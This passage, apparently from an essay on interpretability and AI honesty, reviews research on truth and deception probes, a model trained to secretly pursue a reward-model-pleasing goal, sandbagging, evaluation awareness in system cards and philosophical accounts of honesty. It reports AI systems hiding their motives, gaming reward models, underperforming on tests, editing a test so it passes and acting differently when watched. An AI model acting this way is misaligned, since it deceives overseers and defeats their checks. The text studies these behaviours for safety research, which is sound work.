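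Drawing the prompts at random wouldn't fully solve this, since some mechanisms may be harder to explain than others. As an invented example, suppose a bad mechanism produces 20% of truthful answers, and researchers can explain 30% of the good answers but only 5% of the bad ones. Out of 1,000 truthful answers, they would explain 240 good ones and 10 bad ones, so only 4% of the explained answers would be bad. If they checked 20 explained answers, they would have a 44% chance (0.96^20) of finding no bad ones. They would then wrongly conclude that the bad mechanism produces less than 14% of truthful answers.

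A sample of truthful answers also excludes every falsehood the model has told. Ordinary prompts may seldom give a model an incentive to state a falsehood. If one prompt in 1,000 does, a random sample of 299 prompts has a 74% chance of including no such prompt. Researchers therefore have to create these situations to learn how a model behaves in them.

### Truth and what usually goes with it

The circuit that controls whether Haiku abstains doesn't satisfy the third premise, because it responds to how familiar a name is. This is why Haiku credited Karpathy with a paper he did not write. A probe that separates true statements from false ones can have a similar problem, though it looks like a better candidate.

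*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) explains how this happens when researchers train a probe on a model that is complying with a request for correct answers. In that situation, the true answer is also the *prescribed* answer, meaning the one the model is supposed to give. The two come apart only when the prescribed answer is false:

| Situation | Capital of Australia | True? | Prescribed? |
|---|---|---|---|
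| Model should answer correctly | Canberra | Yes | Yes |
| Model should answer correctly | Sydney | No | No |
| Model should answer "Sydney" | Canberra | Yes | No |
| Model should answer "Sydney" | Sydney | No | Yes |

In the first two rows, the labels for truth and for the prescribed answer are identical. A probe trained on such examples to detect truth is therefore the same probe as one trained to detect the prescribed answer. In the last two rows, the labels are opposite, so the probe's scores on the two tasks must add up to exactly 1. (As with the earlier probe scores, guessing gives 0.5.)

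This matters for studies in which a truth probe seems to fail when a model deceives. The paper cites a score of 0.374 from earlier work on prompted deception. If that probe had learned only from compliant answers, it would score 0.626 as a detector of the prescribed answer. The low score could then mean the probe had been detecting the prescribed answer, so it wouldn't show that the model had lost track of the truth.

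Good results on compliant answers can't show which of the two a probe detects. In one experiment, two probes scored perfectly on new compliant examples but scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same set of other trials. Testing the third premise requires cases where the true answer lacks the features that usually accompany truth. Researchers could choose questions whose true answer is neither the familiar one nor the one the prompt asks for, and check which of the three answers the mechanism follows.

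### A model with a hidden goal

The effect of user pressure is some evidence against the fourth premise. A user's stated opinion can change a model's answer through attention heads that matter much less otherwise. But the model may simply be treating the opinion as evidence. Marks and colleagues (2025) created a clearer case by training a model to pursue a goal and keep it secret.

Marks and colleagues trained the model on text that included fictional documents about a study of biases in reward models, the networks that score replies during post-training. One such bias was a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then used fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to make the model exploit some of these biases but not others. They also penalised it for mentioning the biases, so it did not reveal its motives when asked.

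During this training, the model also became more likely to exploit the biases it had only read about. One was reward models' supposed preference for poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. The model even exploited new biases described in the prompt. This suggests that it had learned a general strategy of pleasing reward models, not just a list of habits.

Lindsey and colleagues looked for the mechanism with a cross-layer transcoder of 10 million features. In ordinary text, one feature was active almost only in passages about the fictional study or its biases. They then tested it on 100 short questions and statements:

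- In the format of a conversation between a human and an assistant, the feature was active in all 100.
- As plain text, it was active in only one, a request for a poem about a rainy day in Paris. Poems are the subject of one of the biases.

The feature was active in all 100 dialogues, which suggests, by the same arithmetic as before, that it is active in at least 97% of short dialogues like these. Five related features were each active in 19% to 100% of the dialogues and in at most 3% of the plain texts.

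Lindsey and colleagues traced three replies and found that these features helped to produce all of them. They then suppressed the features:

| Behaviour | Directly trained? | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a verse about the poem | No | 48% | 12% |
| Urging the user to call 911, after a question about law schools | No | 42% | 6% |
| Urging the user to vote, after the same question | Yes | 56% | 0% |
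| Best ingredient for a soup, in one word | Yes | "Chocolate" | "Vegetables" |

In the soup example, the path from the bias features to "chocolate" was weak. Features for ordinary cooking topics, such as herbs, provided most of the support by promoting "chocolate" directly. Training had evidently created a hardwired habit alongside the general strategy. Suppressing the bias features still changed the answer, so the answer depended on the weaker path too. In a recipe where the habit was stronger, the model might recommend chocolate even without the hidden goal.

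These results are evidence about a disposition, meaning what a system would do across many situations, including ones that haven't come up yet. One explained answer does not provide such evidence, and an explanation of the soup answer alone would have suggested mainly a strange habit about chocolate. Researchers found an internal state that is present in nearly every conversation, whatever the topic, and that influences the reply when the task, such as writing a poem or answering a legal question, leaves room for it. The same features were involved in several unrelated behaviours, two of which nobody had trained directly.

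The case is limited evidence about honesty. Encouraging someone to vote isn't a lie. The model's secrecy about its motives comes much closer to dishonesty, but the three graphs don't explain the secrecy. Lindsey and colleagues also knew the hidden goal, and they trained their transcoder on text that described it.

An auditor usually wouldn't have these advantages. Anthropic later described a replica of the model on its Alignment Science Blog. The replica's goal carried over to new situations, and tests that used only its replies did not expose the goal. Researchers found a relevant feature inside the replica too, but they were unsure whether it would have helped an auditing team discover the goal.

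### How well deception probes transfer

Researchers can test the fourth premise more directly by training a probe on honest and deceptive replies, then checking whether it detects deception in other settings. If it does, different kinds of deception probably share an internal sign, which researchers could look for whenever a falsehood would benefit the model.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) trained probes on pairs of honest and deceptive instructions and on role-play, then tested them on more realistic cases, such as a model that conceals insider trading or deliberately does badly on a test (*sandbagging*). According to *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026), the probes did well in several settings, but Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues emphasised that the probes were not yet robust.

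*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (Yoo and Skapars, 2026) used the same datasets with Llama 3.1 8B. A probe trained on role-play scored 0.874 on one insider-trading test, 0.706 on another and 0.606 on sandbagging. Probes trained directly on the new situations scored at least 0.869 on all three. The activations therefore contained the information needed to detect deception in each test, but the role-play probe relied on the wrong part of them.

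They then broke the activations down into 100 directions and searched for a small set that helped a role-play probe work in other situations. With 7 to 15 of these directions, the probe scored 0.929 on the harder insider-trading test and 0.832 on sandbagging. But they had used labelled examples from the new situations to choose the directions, which an auditor facing a new kind of deception couldn't do. When a language model chose the directions from descriptions alone, the scores fell to 0.881 and 0.662.

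Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, found a sharper contrast in Google's Gemma 3 models. These are the scores for the 27-billion-parameter version:

| Probe trained on | Tested on false answers | Tested on role-play | Tested on contradicted beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| False answers on instruction | 1.00 | 0.460 | 0.147 |
| Deceptive role-play | 0.774 | 1.00 | 0.222 |
| Answers that contradict the model's beliefs | 0.402 | 0.502 | 1.00 |

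Each probe was essentially perfect on its own kind of deception and unreliable on the others. One scored 0.147, far worse than guessing. Reversing its outputs would raise the score to 0.853, so the probe does detect something relevant, but what it detects has the opposite relationship to deception in the new setting. Testing the probes at different layers didn't solve the problem.

Kumar's results also suggest that these probes detect the instruction to deceive, or the model's response to that instruction, rather than the falsehood. In 29–41% of the supposedly deceptive replies to factual questions, the model had answered correctly despite an instruction to lie. The probe scored these replies as highly as successful lies (0.999 and 0.998 in the 4-billion-parameter model).

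Some failures are easier to fix. For example, probes trained on plain replies did poorly when the model wrote like a pirate or a poet. Adding four such styles to the training data raised the average score on four unseen styles to about 0.98. Broader training data therefore helps with changes in style, but this doesn't show that it would help when the model has a new reason to deceive.

Researchers can also easily mistake a shared format for a shared mechanism. *Rift* (2026) reports that a probe trained on lies about geography perfectly detected lies about science and history. The test covered only 12 facts per topic in a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and the lies followed the same template. *Rift* acknowledges that the probe may have learned the template.

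### Why such tests are hard to build

These studies mostly used deception that researchers had asked for or set up through role-play, whereas the fourth premise concerns a model that misleads someone to achieve some end. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers don't yet have enough clear examples of models doing this to know whether a detector works.

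They call it *strategic deception*, systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone else to achieve an outcome. They compare it with simpler kinds of deception in animals. A stick insect deceives predators with the shape of its body. A dog that whines at the door may have learned only that whining gets it into the garden, without any idea of what its owner believes. A poker player who bluffs, by contrast, chooses an action because of its effect on another player's beliefs, and would act differently if those beliefs were different.

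A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice, or one with a hardwired habit of recommending chocolate, is probably more like the dog. The general strategy in the hidden-goal model is harder to classify, since it extends to new biases but might still consist of many learned responses to cues. To find out, researchers would have to change what the model has been told about the reward model and see whether its behaviour changes accordingly. Describing biases in the prompt partly does this.

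Role-play creates another problem. In one test from MASK, a benchmark for honesty, the prompt casts the model as a Secret Service agent guarding classified documents under the White House. The president then asks about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied with a false assurance, but it also described its posture and steady voice, as a novelist would. MASK would count the reply as dishonest. But Gemini may have taken the prompt as a request for fiction, and an actor who says false things on stage isn't trying to deceive the audience. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who would write such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher.

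A prompt can also change what a model takes to be true. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company. Gemini then kept claiming to be Qwen under ordinary questioning, although strong contrary evidence could change its answer. The reply "I am Qwen" would be a lie if the model still represented itself as Gemini, but an honest mistake if the prompt had changed that representation. Telling Gemini to *pretend* to be Qwen didn't have the same effect.

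One way around these problems is to look for any statement that the model takes to be false, whether or not it intends to deceive, as Liars' Bench (Kretschmar et al., 2025) does. Researchers still have to know what the model takes to be true in that context and decide how to treat fiction.

When a model states a plan to deceive in its written reasoning, that reasoning can provide better labels. But a detector tested only on such cases might just recognise the language of deception. It could miss a model that deceives without writing its plan down, the case where an internal detector would be most useful.

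Smith and colleagues are more hopeful about models that take actions, such as coding agents. In conversation, a model can contradict itself, and nobody can easily tell which statement reflects its belief. If an agent edits a test to make it pass and then reports that the test passed, the edit is evidence of what the agent believed.

### Internal evidence in system cards

Developers have begun to use internal evidence in *system cards*, the reports they publish with new models, partly because a model may behave differently if it can tell it is being tested. In its card for Claude Sonnet 5 (June 2026), Anthropic reports that the model seems largely able to distinguish tests from real use in its internal representations. So far, this awareness has had only modest effects on its behaviour.

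This makes the fourth premise harder to test. Researchers may set up a situation where lying would be advantageous, but a model that represents the situation as a test might respond to being tested instead. Anthropic therefore inhibited Claude Opus 4.6's internal representations of evaluation awareness and repeated its tests for deception and sycophancy. If honest behaviour disappeared under this intervention, it would probably have depended on the model's awareness of the test, but the usual controls for strong interventions would matter too.

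Internal evidence can also contradict the impression a model gives. *Section 4a*, a third-party summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that when the model did something it shouldn't, Anthropic regularly found active representations of concealment and rule violation, even when the written reasoning showed no sign of them. The summary also reports large reductions in misleading claims about the model's own actions. A model can therefore improve on ordinary measures of honesty while its internals still give cause for concern in rarer cases.

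*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, argues that some verdicts in that later card are more confident than the methods justify. It objects that the evaluator models come largely from the same family as the model under test, so they may share its blind spots. It also argues that the card underestimates evaluation awareness. The critique doesn't claim that Opus 4.8 is unsafe.

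### Whether honesty needs the right motive

Even a mechanism that passed all these tests might not make a model honest. In an essay for Templeton Ideas, the philosopher Christian Miller describes honest behaviour as not intentionally distorting the facts as one sees them. *Truthful AI* gives a close definition, which also compares statements with beliefs.

The word "intentionally" adds a condition. In *Can We Be Honest?*, an interview in Miller's Book Review, Miller gives the example of falsely claiming to be a chess grandmaster. *Intellectual Honesty and Intellectual Transparency* explains that, on Miller's account, intentional distortion doesn't require a conscious plan, but it does require some kind of positive attitude towards presenting things one way while taking them to be another.

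Miller also requires good motives for honesty to count as a virtue. He borrows Kant's example of a shopkeeper who does the right thing for the wrong reason, charging fair prices only because he worries about losing business. Miller accepts several good reasons for telling the truth, including love, fairness, friendship and duty, but no self-interested ones.

Alternatively, honesty may require only a stable pattern of behaviour across situations. On this view, the shopkeeper is honest if he would charge fair prices in every situation, whatever his reasons. This view suits models better in one respect, because nobody knows whether they have motives. Smith and colleagues point out that we usually infer an animal's beliefs from its actions and its likely desires, such as hunger. With a language model, both the beliefs and the desires are uncertain.

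The fifth premise fails on both views, at least as stated. If honesty is a pattern, a mechanism can help explain or predict the pattern, but the honesty is the pattern itself. If honesty also needs good motives, a mechanism that links statements to beliefs isn't enough, because that mechanism could serve a bad motive.

Motives still matter on the pattern view, because they help to predict where the pattern will break down. Kant's shopkeeper might overcharge a customer who could never find out. A model that tells the truth only because evaluators reward it might stop when it detects that no evaluator is present. The hidden-goal model shows that researchers can sometimes find such a reason inside a network. They could suppress features for pleasing reward models and check whether truthful answers become less common. If they do, the model resembles the shopkeeper. (Training a model with rewards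 for honesty doesn't by itself show this, since a child who learned honesty through praise may no longer be after praise.)

Good motives can also lead to falsehoods. *Honesty*, a paper on respect for the right not to be deceived, criticises Miller for accepting too many motives for honesty. In one example, Jim warns Julie that someone plans to assault her, but only because he cares about her welfare. He might well lie to her if he thought a lie would be better for her. According to the paper, a fully honest person tells the truth out of respect for the other person's right not to be deceived. A chatbot trained mainly to be helpful could have the same weakness as Jim. We couldn't detect this from its accurate answers about capital cities, because the truth and the user's welfare rarely conflict there.

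### What the situationist challenge means for models

The pattern view faces a difficulty that philosophers first raised about people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* (2016) distinguishes two features of a broad character trait, following the philosopher John Doris:

- **Stability:** the person behaves the same way whenever a similar situation comes up.
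- **Consistency:** the person behaves the same way across very different situations that call for the trait.

John Doris and Gilbert Harman argued that most people lack broad traits, because small changes in a situation can greatly change their behaviour. In one experiment, people heard a crash and a woman's cries of pain from the next room. Of those who were alone, 70% tried to help, compared with 7% of those in a room with a stranger who did nothing. Doris accepts that people have *local* traits, which are stable only within a narrow range of situations.

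Experiments on cheating show something similar for honesty. In a study Miller describes, people took a 20-question maths test and received 50 cents for each correct answer. They averaged 7.97 correct answers when they had no chance to cheat, and claimed an average of 13.22 when they could mark and shred their own papers. In a related experiment, people who could cheat claimed an average of 13.09 without an honour code and 7.91 after reading and signing one. Miller warns against relying on a few such studies, since some in this field have failed to replicate and at least one used fraudulent data.

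Defenders of virtue reply that these results do not threaten the idea of good character, because philosophers since Plato and Aristotle have thought virtue is rare. Others suggest that competing virtues explain some of the behaviour. Neither reply makes it safe to infer a broad trait from a narrow range of behaviour.

The same caution applies to models, perhaps more strongly. Smith and colleagues argue that a model's beliefs depend on context far more than a person's do. A model could be reliably accurate about capital cities when the user is neutral but give in when the user objects. Explaining 20 answers to similar questions, or even 2,000, would support the claim that the model's honesty is stable, but would provide little evidence that it is consistent across different situations. To test consistency, the explained answers should cover situations that differ in the ways most likely to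 matter, such as whether the user objects, whether the model believes someone is checking, and whether a false answer would earn a higher reward.

Some evidence suggests that models can also have broad traits. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* discusses earlier work in which training on insecure code made models behave badly on unrelated prompts. One interpretation is that training shifted the models into a different general mode of behaviour. If honesty worked this way, a model's honesty in one kind of situation would be better evidence of its honesty in others. But deception probes transfer poorly, which suggests that researchers shouldn't assume this.

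### Two models with the same answers

The best argument for looking inside models is that two of them can give identical replies on every test for different reasons. Model A might give the answer it represents as true, while model B gives the answer it predicts an evaluator will accept. If the evaluator always knows the right answer, the replies will match, and more tests of the same kind won't tell the models apart. Researchers might be able to distinguish them by changing each model's representation of what the evaluator will accept, which should change model B's answers but not model A's.

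Whether this would reveal a difference in honesty depends partly on what beliefs are. Smith and colleagues hold that a system has a belief to the extent that saying it has that belief helps predict its behaviour. On that view, two models that would behave identically in every possible situation are equally honest. Internal evidence is still useful because no one can test every situation, and models A and B would probably behave differently once the evaluator made a mistake. Someone who thinks honesty requires good motives could regard B as dishonest even if the two never behaved differently.

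Internal methods could not detect deception in some systems. Smith and colleagues imagine a model that is just an enormous table of stored replies. Some of the replies might be deceptive by any outside standard, but nothing in the table's structure would distinguish them from the honest ones. Real models aren't like this, but they may still deceive in many different ways without any common internal sign, much as a chess program can repeatedly attack in the same style without containing a component for that style.

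Internal evidence is often better at refuting honesty than at confirming it. To refute it, researchers need to find one mechanism that regularly makes the model assert what it represents as false. To confirm it, they would have to rule out every such mechanism, including any that their tools can't detect. A simple calculation with invented numbers illustrates the difference. Suppose that half of all models are dishonest, and that an internal test finds a sign of deception in 60% of these. The results then depend on how often the test raises a false alarm:

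| False alarms among honest models | Chance the model is dishonest if the test finds a sign | Chance if it finds nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 97% | 29% |
| 20% | 75% | 33% |

If a test gives few false alarms, a positive result is almost conclusive, but a negative one still leaves a substantial chance that the model is dishonest. A positive result is also much less conclusive when false alarms are common. Features for deception might also be active when a model writes a villain's lines, analyses a fraud case or considers a lie and rejects it. Researchers would therefore need to show that the suspected mechanism caused a false statement to a real user, ideally by suppressing the mechanism and finding that the model then tells the truth. They would also need clear examples of honest and deceptive models to measure the false-alarm rate, and Smith and colleagues find such examples lacking.
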